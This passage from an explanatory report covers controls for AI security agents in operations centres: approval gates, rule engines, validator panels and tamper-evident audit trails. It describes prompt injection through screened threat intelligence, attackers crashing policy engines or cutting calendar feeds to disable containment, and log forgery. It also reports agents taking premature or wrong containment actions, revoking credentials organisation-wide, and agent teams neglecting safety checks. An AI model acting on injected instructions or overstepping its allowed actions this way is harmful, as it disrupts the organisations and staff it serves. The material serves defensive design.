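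The migration case also leaves it unclear how to classify the account freeze. SecODD lists freezing a service account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action, yet the agent does it in the reversible state. If the freeze is high-impact, two people had to approve it, and the finding that human oversight passed no longer holds. Unfreezing the account also doesn't recover the transactions that failed while it was frozen. An organisation would need to settle such cases before an incident, because the classification determines who has to approve the action.

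### A mass lockout and the safe harbour

In the other incident, maintenance disrupts the clocks that a login system relies on. Employees sign in with time-based one-time codes, so many valid codes suddenly fail. The agent misclassifies these failures as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation before involving a person.

This action is also outside the envelope, and here human oversight fails too. With the same weights and a P_int of 0.2, L is 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74. Kang and colleagues mention only the first two terms of the formula for this case. But the late escalation and the lack of testing for clock errors also look like broken safe-harbour conditions, which would raise L to 0.94. If one fault can count more than once, different auditors may give the same incident very different scores.

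The proposed remedies are more useful than the score. Under them, the agent can no longer revoke credentials across the organisation, and any high-impact action on accounts needs approval from both a SOC supervisor and the owner of the identity system. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent must return to the advisory state or halt. The SOC can still use smaller measures, such as slowing login attempts, asking for another login factor, or blocking only the suspicious source.

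To qualify for the safe harbour, an organisation must meet all seven conditions:

| Condition | What the organisation must have |
|---|---|
| Declared envelope | A numbered version of the envelope and a list of forbidden actions |
| Human oversight | Advance authorisation and timely review of high-impact actions |
| Independent evaluation | Results from simulated attacks and from trials in which the agent decides but does not act |
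| Tamper-evident logging | Records of inputs, model and policy versions, scores, commands, overrides and updates |
| Update integrity | Safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline |
| Working override | Several override channels, and regular rehearsals of override and rollback |
| Incident reporting | Reports to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days |

Despite its name, the safe harbour gives no automatic legal immunity. It is a way to organise evidence that an organisation took reasonable care.

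Both incidents are thought experiments, and their audit results follow from the assumptions. Kang and colleagues took no measurements in a working SOC, and they acknowledge that the thresholds and weights need calibrating with data from real SOCs. The scenarios show that an auditor could apply the framework, but not that it would prevent mistakes.

### Naming an owner and an end date

A permission can stay in force long after everyone has forgotten why it was so broad. An autonomy matrix addresses this with a table that has one row for each workflow, such as suspending accounts or removing phishing emails. Each row sets separate levels of independence for reading data, changing it, sending messages, spending money and deleting things. It also records the person accountable for the agent's actions, the points at which someone must approve them, the remaining risk and the permission's expiry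 date.

For the accountant's case, a row might let the agent read sign-in records freely but require an analyst to approve every suspension. The head of the SOC would be accountable for the workflow, and the row would expire at the end of March. If nobody renewed it, the agent would need approval even to read the records. After three months without a wrongful suspension, the head of the SOC might let the agent suspend up to five ordinary accounts per incident on its own. Two wrongful suspensions, or a new version of the model, would prompt an early review of that decision.

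A manager can fill in such a table in an afternoon, which is an advantage over listing 126 combinations. But the table has no separate columns for time or data sensitivity, so someone has to write those limits into each row. SecODD handles time and data sensitivity well and requires a version number for the envelope, but it sets no expiry date. The two approaches can be used together if every permitted combination has an owner and an end date.

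### What customers can restrict in current products

Security products already offer some of these limits as settings. Microsoft's containment feature, automatic attack disruption, uses the opposite default to SecODD. It can contain any supported asset that the customer hasn't excluded. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, administrators can exclude particular users, device groups and internet addresses. Microsoft advises against this because exclusions weaken protection. To turn the feature off completely, customers must open a support case.

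Administrators choose a level of automation for each group of devices, but the settings are easy to misread. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption can run without manual approval at the "semi" levels, so containment doesn't wait for approval even at the semi level that requires it for all remediation actions. To exclude the devices from containment, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which also stops automated investigation.

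An exclusion may not cover every automatic response either. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, custom detection rules could still trigger responses on excluded accounts. Other software can also undo a correct containment. Microsoft warns that routines that regularly check whether all current employees have working accounts could re-enable an account that attack disruption has just disabled. In the accountant's case, this might let the thief back into her mailbox.

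Microsoft reports that it maintains at least 99% precision for containment. It tests new detectors in audit mode before releasing them widely, and customers can undo any automatic action. Even at 99% precision, a thousand containments could include ten false positives, and these may be concentrated in unusual periods such as migrations.

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, requires approval for some actions in its Cortex products. It marks these actions as sensitive and promises that they never run automatically. However, it also says that administrators can mark a built-in action as non-sensitive, which removes the approval step. The layer should therefore treat any change to these markings as a policy change, with its own approval and record.

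Darktrace, which sells software that detects and blocks unusual network activity, lets customers restrict automatic responses to certain times, devices or events. The software can also block one type of connection, or allow only a device's normal activity, instead of cutting the device off completely. CrowdStrike similarly promises that users can define what its software automates, when, and under what conditions.

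Darktrace reports that many customers start by confirming each action and switch to full autonomy within weeks. A trial of a few weeks could be long enough to find common errors, but it may not include a major migration or the end of a financial year.

### Rules that software cannot check

A limit works only if the orchestration layer can determine, when the agent acts, whether the limit applies. Koch and Wellbrock (2026) develop this point in *Beyond Task Success*, drawing on a review of 24 papers and standards. They argue that a rule is a good candidate for run-time enforcement if software can observe the relevant event, decide whether the rule applies, and intervene early enough. If software can't do all of this but the records can later establish what happened, auditors should check compliance with the rule afterwards. Other rules need human judgement or belong in the system's design.

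An orchestration layer can enforce "Never isolate a production server" if the inventory is correct. It can enforce "Never isolate a server during a migration" only if it has access to an accurate schedule. It can't reliably enforce "Contain an attack only when the benefit outweighs the disruption", because people may disagree about whether the benefit is greater even when they have all the facts.

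Koch and Wellbrock consider a rule like the last one misplaced, and warn that forcing such rules into software can cause harm. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent's policy blocks every supplier outside the approved catalogue, including one the company legitimately needs in an emergency. A security policy could fail in the same way if it stopped an agent from isolating a production server while ransomware was spreading from it.

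SecODD partly addresses this problem by returning the agent to the advisory state when information about planned changes is missing or out of date. Software may be unable to determine whether renamed files indicate a migration or an attack, but it can more easily detect that the change calendar was last updated six hours ago. In the migration case, the agent would only have proposed isolating the server, and an analyst could have called the engineers first.

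This doesn't help when the information is wrong but looks current. If engineers start a migration without filing a request, an up-to-date calendar won't show it, so the layer can't tell that night from an ordinary one, although an auditor may be able to later. Rules based on data sensitivity have the same weakness, since the layer can't protect a confidential database that nobody has labelled.

Returning to advisory mode also slows the SOC. An intruder who can cut the connection to the change calendar could disable automatic containment just before starting the ransomware. The night team from the drills above would then be ready within two minutes only about 60% of the time.

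The fallback should therefore depend on the action. Without a calendar, the agent might still isolate a single staff laptop, which is usually easy to undo, but only propose isolating a server. The loss of the calendar should also raise an alert, since it may be part of the attack.

### Planned changes and the outages of November 2026

Ordinary changes can do a lot of damage, as a series of outages in the United States showed in November 2026, though security agents did not cause them. Microsoft 365's email failed for millions of people, several large banks had problems, and a network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Officials told a House committee that the cause was routine maintenance and patching, not cyberattacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*).

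AI may have contributed to the outages indirectly by finding so many flaws. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a newspaper report in which three people described private talks with members of Congress. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly blamed the outages on hurried fixes to flaws that AI models had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. These accounts are mostly second-hand and don't identify the patches, so the exact causes remain uncertain.

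Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

Frequent patching makes change windows more important and harder to use. Updates can restart services, replace files and interrupt logins, any of which may look like an attack. But if a large company is always updating something, a company-wide change window would keep the agent in advisory mode almost permanently. The window should cover only the systems engineers are changing and those that depend on them.

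The Microsoft 365 outage is the best documented. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden defect that caused trouble when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak, all at the same time. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others, which then failed as well. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. The defect came from a July update that Constantin does not describe as a security fix, so this case is evidence about changes in general.

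An agent that isolated a few of those gateway servers on a busy day might have triggered the same collapse, even if its verdict was correct. The layer therefore needs data on how much spare capacity a service has and whether engineers are working on it. Rollback can also fail. Microsoft's usual tools couldn't quickly reverse the defect because the update was already months old.

SecODD's safe harbour may encourage the kind of hurried patching seen in the outages, because it requires organisations to install safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline. The deadline makes sense for an agent with a known flaw, but it would be safer to let an organisation miss it if the agent stays in advisory mode until the organisation has tested the update.

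## What checks must a proposed action pass before it runs?

An action inside the operating envelope can still be a mistake. The policy may let the agent suspend staff accounts, but it can't establish that someone stole this accountant's password, or that suspending her account is better than only ending her open sessions. Automated response systems therefore run further checks on a proposed action before carrying it out. In *Agentra*, Patel, Mitra and colleagues (2026) describe a long sequence of such checks and test several by adding them one at a time.

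### One plan through Agentra

Agentra starts when a detection tool raises an alert. For the accountant's sign-in, it would build a fixed-format record of the suspicious address, the timeline, the severity, a likely cause, and the matching entries in ATT&CK and D3FEND. The agents that plan the response read this record instead of the raw logs.

A "Moderator" agent fetches anything else they need, such as past incidents, company policies and outside threat intelligence. It screens this material for hidden instructions, unapproved sources, D3FEND techniques that don't exist, and claims that contradict the company's records. It rejects suspect text or rewrites it and notes its origin.

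The "Planner", a language model, then keeps an existing playbook, extends it or writes a new one. Suppose it proposes to end the accountant's open sessions, suspend her account and isolate her laptop. The Planner cannot access the tools that do these things, so if a hidden instruction gets past the Moderator and misleads the Planner, the immediate result is only a bad plan.

One or more "Validators", also language models, review the plan. Each votes yes or no and gives a reason, and the plan needs at least k approvals from n Validators, for example two out of three. If it gets too few, the Planner revises it. If it still has too few after a fixed number of rounds, Agentra passes the case to the SOC with the Validators' comments. An approved plan goes to an analyst, who can still reject it.

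The analyst approves the plan for the situation at the time the Planner wrote it. Before acting, Agentra compares the affected systems with the snapshot the Planner used. If engineers have started a migration since then, the approval lapses and the analysis starts again. Australian, American, British and other allied cyber agencies warn of a similar problem in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

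Each action then has to pass three checks. The first is against the action catalogue, which includes actions such as isolating a machine, revoking a login token, blocking an address and opening a ticket. If the Planner proposes an action that isn't in the catalogue, Agentra rejects it. The second is a consistency check, which would stop a plan that isolates a laptop and then tries to copy a file from it over the network.

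The third gate scores the action's risk from the importance of the asset, the blast radius and how easily someone can reverse the action. Fixed thresholds convert the score into one of three tiers: advise, approve or senior approve. If the action needs a more senior approval than it has, Agentra holds it. The allied agencies likewise want designers or operators, not the AI system, to decide when a human must approve. By contrast, the main agent chooses the tier in the runtime that Fatouros and colleagues designed for banks.

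Agentra's published algorithm runs each action as soon as it passes the gates, before checking the next one. It could therefore suspend the accountant's account and then reject the action to isolate her laptop, leaving her unable to work while the thief's program keeps running. It also compares the systems with the snapshot only once, before the first action. A safer version would check the whole plan before starting and repeat the comparison before each action. It would also calculate the risk score before the analyst's review, so the analyst can see it.

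### The test on 120 events

Patel and colleagues took 120 events, 58 malicious and 62 harmless, from three public collections of security data. Some of the harmless events were falsely labelled with an attack technique, to test whether a wrong alert would mislead the system. The published counts imply that there were 30 of these.

The baseline was a set of fixed playbooks that looked up the labeled technique and returned a stored response. Patel and colleagues then added Agentra's components one at a time, using five pairings of Planner and Validator. A response counted as correct if the plan cited at least one D3FEND technique from the attack's reference list.

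They summarised the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of responses that went to real attacks) with recall R (the share of attacks that got a correct response):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The fixed playbooks responded correctly to 32 of the 58 attacks and responded to 15 mislabelled events, for a precision of 32/47 = 0.68, a recall of 32/58 = 0.55 and an F1 of 0.61. The best full system used Qwen3-32B as the Planner and Mistral Small as the Validator. It responded correctly to 52 attacks and responded to 14 mislabelled events, for a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.84.

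Almost all of this improvement came from catching more attacks, since false positives fell only from 15 to 14. The scoring may also have missed some false positives, because a harmless event has no attack technique and so no reference list, and a response to it apparently couldn't count as an error. Citing a suitable defence is also much easier than stopping an attack.

The results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the Planner and Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model, as the Validator show the trade-off most clearly:

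| System | Correct responses to attacks (of 58) | Responses to mislabelled harmless events (of 30) | Projected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed playbooks | 32 | 15 | 0.0% |
| Planner added | 52 | 29 | 16.0% |
| Validator added | 52 | 25 | 17.5% |
| Screened intelligence added | 56 | 28 | 0.9% |
| Company context added (full system) | 58 | 27 | 0.0% |

The full system caught every attack and had no projected harmful actions, yet it responded to 90% of the mislabelled harmless events. Those responses didn't count as harmful because the harm measure is very narrow. It covers only plans that recommend an irreversible action for an event labelled as an early stage of an attack, when an intruder is still exploring. Disconnecting a healthy payment server for an afternoon wouldn't count, because someone can reconnect it. Wiping a healthy server wouldn't count either if the event was falsely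 labelled as a later stage.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, notes that an agent can detect every attack by calling everything an attack, which is useless in practice. It estimates that experienced analysts detect about 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The full system with Sonnet dismissed 10% of the mislabelled events, and the pairing with the best F1 dismissed 53%. The comparison is rough because Patel and colleagues designed these false alarms to mislead.

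Projected harm fell most, from 17.5% to 0.9%, at the step that added screened intelligence. But that step introduced outside information, the Moderator and a check on the plan's D3FEND techniques together, so the test can't separate their effects. The D3FEND check also acts directly on the citations that the scoring counts.

Patel and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences in the results may be due to chance. They simulated the analyst's approval and used a fixed map of dependencies to predict harm, without carrying out any actions. The public datasets may also have been in the models' training data.

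The most important omission is a test that plants malicious instructions in the text the Moderator screens. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that such screening is hard because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways to get past a filter. He recommends limiting what the system can do instead of relying on keeping malicious text out.

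He cites a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under this rule, a security agent could take almost no containment actions, because attackers write much of the evidence it reads. Agentra's separation of planning from execution is a workable compromise, but the later checks must still work if an attacker has influenced the plan.

### Agents that act too soon

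Other agents also overreact. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four of the strongest models at the start of 2026 on 40 simulated incidents each. Every incident involved a real phishing attack that progressed over up to 15 steps. The agent could search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block domains and reset users' credentials.

When the models acted, they all identified the real threat, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every incident, at step 4 on average, and had the highest rate of mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until step 10.6 on average and had the lowest rate.

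Sonnet's better result came partly from acting less often. It contained something in only 62.5% of incidents, and made a mistake in 72% of those (0.45 / 0.625). DeepSeek 3.2 acted in 92.5% of incidents and made a mistake in 70% of those, so waiting longer doesn't seem to be enough to prevent mistakes.

Barnes also measured how often the agents had fetched trusted evidence about a machine, domain or user before acting on it. They did so for only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions. Ordinary code can enforce this check, because the orchestration layer tracks which records the agent has retrieved. For example, it could block the isolation of a machine until the agent has fetched trusted evidence about that machine. In this test, the rule would have held up roughly half of the containment actions until the agent did so, though the agent might still misread the evidence.

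### Ranking the possible responses

Agentra uses its risk score to determine who must approve an action, while *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) uses a score to choose the action itself. In the paper's example, an attacker has phished a finance analyst's password, and the analyst's account requests access to a database server it has never used.

A language model first suggests three explanations and rates its confidence in each: someone is using a stolen password to move through the network (0.74), someone is abusing login tickets to gain more privileges (0.52), or there is a harmless misconfiguration (0.21). Ordinary code then compares these explanations with a map of the network and its permissions, and discards any that look impossible. Finally, AgentSOC ranks the responses:

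Score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

| Response | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Monitor only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

AgentSOC therefore recommends isolating the workstation. This recommendation depends on the low estimate of business impact, which came from simplified rules, not live business data. If the impact were 0.50 because other staff relied on a program on that workstation, isolation would score 0.494, slightly below disabling the account.

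Isolation would score higher than monitoring here even with a business impact of 1.0. Its score would still be 0.344, because a weighted sum lets strong containment outweigh any amount of disruption. AgentSOC partly solves this with a separate limit on business impact, above which an analyst has to decide, and this limit probably improves safety more than the score does.

The score also leaves out the chance that there is no attack. In the example, AgentSOC discarded the harmless explanation before scoring because its map showed no service or task connecting the analyst to the server. The map would also show no connection if the analyst had a legitimate task that nobody had recorded, such as a migration.

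Roy and Singh demonstrated the whole process on one case. They used real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory but an invented network of 50 nodes, and they only simulated the response. The process took about half a second, nearly all of it in the language model. The demonstration shows the parts can work together quickly but gives almost no evidence that the rankings are good.

### Why ordinary code should make the final decision

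A language model can help find explanations and draft plans, but it shouldn't make the final decision on whether an action runs. Oracle built a prototype around the principle that an agent never approves its own action. A separate, deterministic rule engine called Open Policy Agent checks each proposal against written rules and returns "allow" or "deny".

For the accountant's case, a rule might look like this in simplified form:

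```
deny by default

allow "suspend account" if:
    the account belongs to ordinary staff
    and the mail log shows a new forwarding rule
    and an analyst approved this action in the last 10 minutes
    and the agent has suspended fewer than 5 accounts this hour
```

If all four conditions hold, the engine allows the suspension. If the agent then tries to suspend a sixth account within the hour, the engine refuses, however convincing the agent's reasons. Months later, a reviewer can rerun the rule on the saved facts and see which condition failed.

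The rule is also harder to attack than an instruction to the model. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that an attacker can't use a prompt to override a rule engine's rules, because they aren't part of the text that the model reads. A hidden message that claims an emergency may lead the agent to try to suspend fifty accounts, but the engine still limits it to five.

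To enforce the limit of five, the engine must keep a record of earlier actions. If it checked each action separately, an agent could lock out the whole finance department one low-risk suspension at a time. *Trident* (2026) describes policies that keep this kind of record by tracking a task's progress and saving values for later checks.

Oracle's prototype adds a second check, which compares each action with the user's task. In its example, a user asks for a sales report and the agent tries to delete the file. The prototype blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it, even though the user has permission to delete the file. In a SOC, this check could stop an agent investigating the accountant's account from suspending the finance director's.

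Real intruders often move from one account to another, and the agent may have a good reason to follow them. *Trident* handles this with two limits. A language model writes a narrow limit for each task, and an action may exceed it if approved. But no action may exceed the outer limit, which an administrator writes in advance and neither the agent nor its user can change.

Rules like these can be very effective against hidden instructions, but they can also reduce the number of ordinary tasks a model completes. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a rule system on office tasks in which attackers had planted instructions in emails, web pages and similar material. On the harder of two benchmarks, the attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in at most 0.7% with the rules. However, one model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, completed only 60.0%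 of its ordinary tasks with the rules, compared with 76.7% without them.

The rules reduced task completion much more on unfamiliar work. When Zhang and colleagues used rules developed on the other benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the model completed only 10.0% of its tasks. A SOC could have the same problem if it wrote its rules for incidents involving stolen accounts and then faced a new kind of attack. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* warns that developers may turn the protection off if the rules are too narrow.

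A SOC also has to decide what happens when the rule engine fails. The usual advice is to block every action the agent proposes, which makes sense for an agent that handles payments. But blocking containment actions can let ransomware spread, and an attacker might crash the engine to cause this. The SOC therefore needs a way to contain attacks manually, without the engine.

### What a rule engine cannot judge

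Suppose the accountant created the forwarding rule herself so that a colleague could handle her invoices during her holiday, then signed in from her hotel. All four conditions would hold, so the sample rule would allow the suspension even though suspending her would be a mistake. The engine can check whether an action meets the written conditions, but not whether those conditions are good enough.

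*ToolGuardian* (2026), which also uses written rules to control agents, states that its rules specify a policy but don't prove that the policy is complete. It recommends having other people write test scenarios and running mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately damage a rule to see whether any test fails.

A fixed rule can also depend on a model's judgement. The sample rule requires a *new* forwarding rule, which the mail log can confirm, but if it required a *suspicious* one, someone would have to decide what counts as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to determine some facts of this kind, such as whether part of a request came from an untrusted source, and then apply fixed rules to the answer. This limits the model to a small, well-defined question, but a wrong answer will consistently lead the engine to the wrong decision.

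*ToolGuardian* found that language models could be useful for evaluating policies within a structured process, but were less convincing as the only authority. One sensible approach is to let a model's objection stop an action or send it to a person, but never let a model's approval override a failed condition. However, a model that rejects too many actions can block the response to a real attack.

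### Do agents catch each other's mistakes?

The allied agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a human approve actions with high stakes. Companies often have a similar rule that two people must approve a large payment, but the evidence for using language models as joint approvers is fairly weak.

In Agentra's test, adding the Validator had very different effects on the five pairings:

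| Planner and Validator | Correct responses to attacks (of 58) | Responses to mislabelled events (of 30) | Projected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, writing new plans | 29 → 27 | 8 → 6 | 4.3% → 6.3% |
| Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, starting from playbooks | 32 → 17 | 17 → 8 | 10.4% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-32B and Foundation-Sec-8B | 23 → 20 | 10 → 13 | 5.4% → 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Foundation-Sec-8B | 52 → 52 | 29 → 25 | 16.0% → 17.5% |
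| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 → 8 | 24 → 1 | 14.2% → 33.3% |

The Validator reduced responses to mislabelled events in four of the five pairings, but the rate of projected harm also rose in four. In the last pairing, Sonnet rejected most of GPT-5's plans, many debates ran out of time, and recall fell from 0.91 to 0.14. With so few plans left, a handful of bad ones could account for the 33.3%. The smaller changes in the table may be due to chance.

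Patel and colleagues used only one Validator in each pairing, partly because their hardware couldn't run several large ones at once. A larger panel might do better, but only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. If k models have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is:

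n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases. The models were older and the task was unrelated to security, but the result suggests that a SOC shouldn't treat three matching votes as three independent checks.

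Letting the models debate may not help much either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on right-or-wrong verdicts and found that no debate did better than its strongest member alone. A yes-or-no verdict gives the models little to discuss, and a confident model can talk another out of a correct answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate improved accuracy only slightly over an initial majority vote and consistently increased how often all three agents agreed on a wrong answer. An analyst may trust a unanimous recommendation more than they should.

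Results are more mixed when agents judge whether evidence supports a claim, which is closer to a Validator's job. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a panel of three agents with a single agent on six datasets. The panel was reliably better on two and reliably worse on one. Differences in accuracy ranged from +8.5 to −4.4 percentage points. The panel and the single agent used different versions of the model, so the debate may not explain these differences. The panel's agents shared a model and evidence, and their errors were strongly correlated.

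Agentra's Validators have the same weakness because they read the same screened material as the Planner. If a poisoned threat report gets past the Moderator, it can mislead all of them. Giving one Validator its own access to a different source, such as the change calendar or the list of approved holidays, would probably help more than adding two more Validators that read the same material.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a different question, who in a team of agents takes responsibility for safety. They asked teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had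 to choose between safety and cost, much as a SOC has to weigh the harm from an attack against the disruption of stopping it.

When Claude Mythos Preview agents built software to detect sepsis, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower if a team built it than if a single agent did. The gap was about 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A SOC therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from tests on a different task.

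Srinivasan and colleagues tried reviews by dedicated reviewers, by the other programmers and by the manager. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the system as a whole. None of this reliably closed the gap. They had more success when the manager made one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. They also had the manager write a safety specification and share it with the team.

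In the sepsis task, the safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, averaged across the five models. The specification alone raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable, while the lead worked unevenly on two of the models and the specification alone gave modest, inconsistent help.

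The main reason seems to be that agents in a team stick to their own part. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished software or to fix problems they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the news task. This may also explain why reviews did so little, since a reviewer can approve every part without anyone checking whether the whole is safe.

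Agentra divides its work in a similar way, and none of its agents is responsible for whether the business can still function after the response. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and no security tasks, but a SOC could try the same remedy. A specification might require payroll to keep running in the last week of the month and forbid isolating both mail gateways at once. A safety lead would then check the whole plan against the specification and could change or stop it, while the rule engine would still decide whether each action may run.

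## What should the audit trail record, and what does it prove?

Suppose the accountant's case passes every check and the layer suspends her account at 03:17. Three months later she disputes the suspension. She was on holiday and missed a payment deadline, and she wants to know why a program locked her out. By then, the analyst who approved the suspension has left the company and the supplier has replaced the model, so whoever reviews the case must rely almost entirely on the audit trail.

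### What a reviewer needs to reconstruct one action

An ordinary software log may show that a program called a tool and that the call succeeded. Darinor, in *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), lists three questions that such logs leave open when the program is an agent: what the model saw, why it picked that tool, and whose authority it acted under. To answer them and check the rest of the decision, a reviewer would need roughly the following:

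| What to record | In the accountant's case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The alert about the foreign sign-in and the detection rule that raised it |
| Evidence | The text the model received, including the sign-in records and the new forwarding rule |
| Versions | The model, its instructions, the policy and the tools in use that night |
| Options | Ending her sessions, suspending her account, isolating her laptop, or waiting |
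| Permission | The rule that allowed the suspension, and the facts the rule engine used |
| Approval | The analyst's name, the time, and what the approval screen showed |
| Command | The exact request to the system that manages accounts |
| Result | That system's reply, and the state of the account afterwards |
| Reversal | Who restored the account, when and why, and what remained broken |

The evidence is the easiest of these to record incorrectly. An agent might fetch fifty sign-in records, while the harness, the software that runs the agent, passes only the latest twenty to the model to save space. A list of queries would then suggest that the model had seen all fifty. The layer should therefore save the text just before sending it to the model. Darinor recommends doing this in the harness because every input and tool call already passes through it.

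The audit trail should record which versions of the policy and the model were in use for each decision. Without the policy version, a reviewer may judge an old decision by new rules. If the policy allowed five suspensions an hour in December and allows ten in March, a December refusal to make a sixth suspension in an hour will look like a fault under the March policy. A product name alone may not identify the model, since a supplier can update a model without renaming it.

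The audit trail should record the agent's options, including those the agent rejected and those the orchestration layer refused. It should also record the agent's written reasons as text the model produced, which doesn't prove that they are true.

An organisation also can't rely on the model's supplier to keep these records. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and doesn't retain it for customers on zero-retention terms. Some intrusions go undetected for months, so the supplier's records from the first day of an intrusion may be deleted long before anyone knows to ask for them.

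### Whose action was it?

If the agent uses the analyst's own login, the account system will record that the analyst suspended the accountant. Nobody can then tell the analyst's decisions from the agent's, and he may have to answer for a suspension he never saw.

Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and the record needs separate fields for who requested the investigation and who approved the suspension, since these may be different people. If an alert started the work and the policy required no approval, the record can name the person who owns that permission, such as the head of the SOC, because software can't be held accountable.

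Delegation makes actions harder to trace. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the second agent's records should still include the person who started the task and the narrower permissions that came with the delegated part. Giving each run its own ID also helps. If ten copies of the same agent share one identity, a reviewer may know that "the containment agent" acted but not which copy, or what that copy had read.

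### How a hash chain reveals a change

A record is less useful if someone can edit it without detection. The usual protection starts with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The function is public, but nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

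A hash chain includes the previous hash in each new calculation:

hash of record n = H(record n, hash of record n − 1)

A toy hash chain can be calculated by hand. The starting hash is 5. Each record's hash is found by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the minute of the event, and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the analyst approved the suspension at 03:18, a minute after the layer carried it out, and someone later changes the approval time to 03:16 to hide this.

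| Record | Minute | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the sign-in log | 14 | 49 | 49 |
| Layer suspends the account | 17 | 60 | 60 |
| Analyst approves | 18, changed to 16 | 38 | 36 |
| Analyst closes the case | 40 | 06 | 92 |

The change alters the hash of the approval and of every record after it. An auditor who noted "06" when the case closed will calculate 92 and know that something has changed. A forger could easily find another edit that also ends in 06, because this toy example has only 100 possible hashes, but the same search is infeasible with SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶.

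A forger who controls the whole log can still edit a record and recalculate every hash after it, so the chain looks valid. The forger can also delete the last hundred records, since the shorter chain is still valid. To detect either change, someone else has to hold a recent hash and the number of records it covers. The layer could send both to an outside auditor every few minutes with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Records written since the last copy was sent remain unprotected.

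### Finding one record among a million

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove that one record belongs to a large log. If the auditor holds only the latest hash, the company has to supply every record from the disputed one onward so that the auditor can recompute it. That could mean hundreds of thousands of records, many of them about other employees.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of records in pairs until one hash is left. With eight records, the software hashes each one, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two, and the two into a single hash called the root, which the auditor keeps.

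```
                  root
           /                \
        1–4                  5–8
       /    \               /    \
    1–2      3–4         5–6      7–8
    / \      / \         / \      / \
   1   2    3   4       5   6    7   8
```

The company can prove that record 3 belongs to the log without showing the auditor the other seven records. It supplies record 3 and three hashes. The auditor hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4, then with the hash for 1–2, and then with the hash for 5–8. If the final hash matches the root, record 3 was in the log when the software calculated the root.

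Each extra level in a Merkle tree doubles the number of records it can cover but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A dishonest operator might still keep two versions of the log and give one root to the accountant's lawyer and another to the auditor, so the recipients need to compare roots. They also need to check, with a similar short proof, that each new root comes from a log that extends the old one instead of replacing it.

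### Storage that refuses changes

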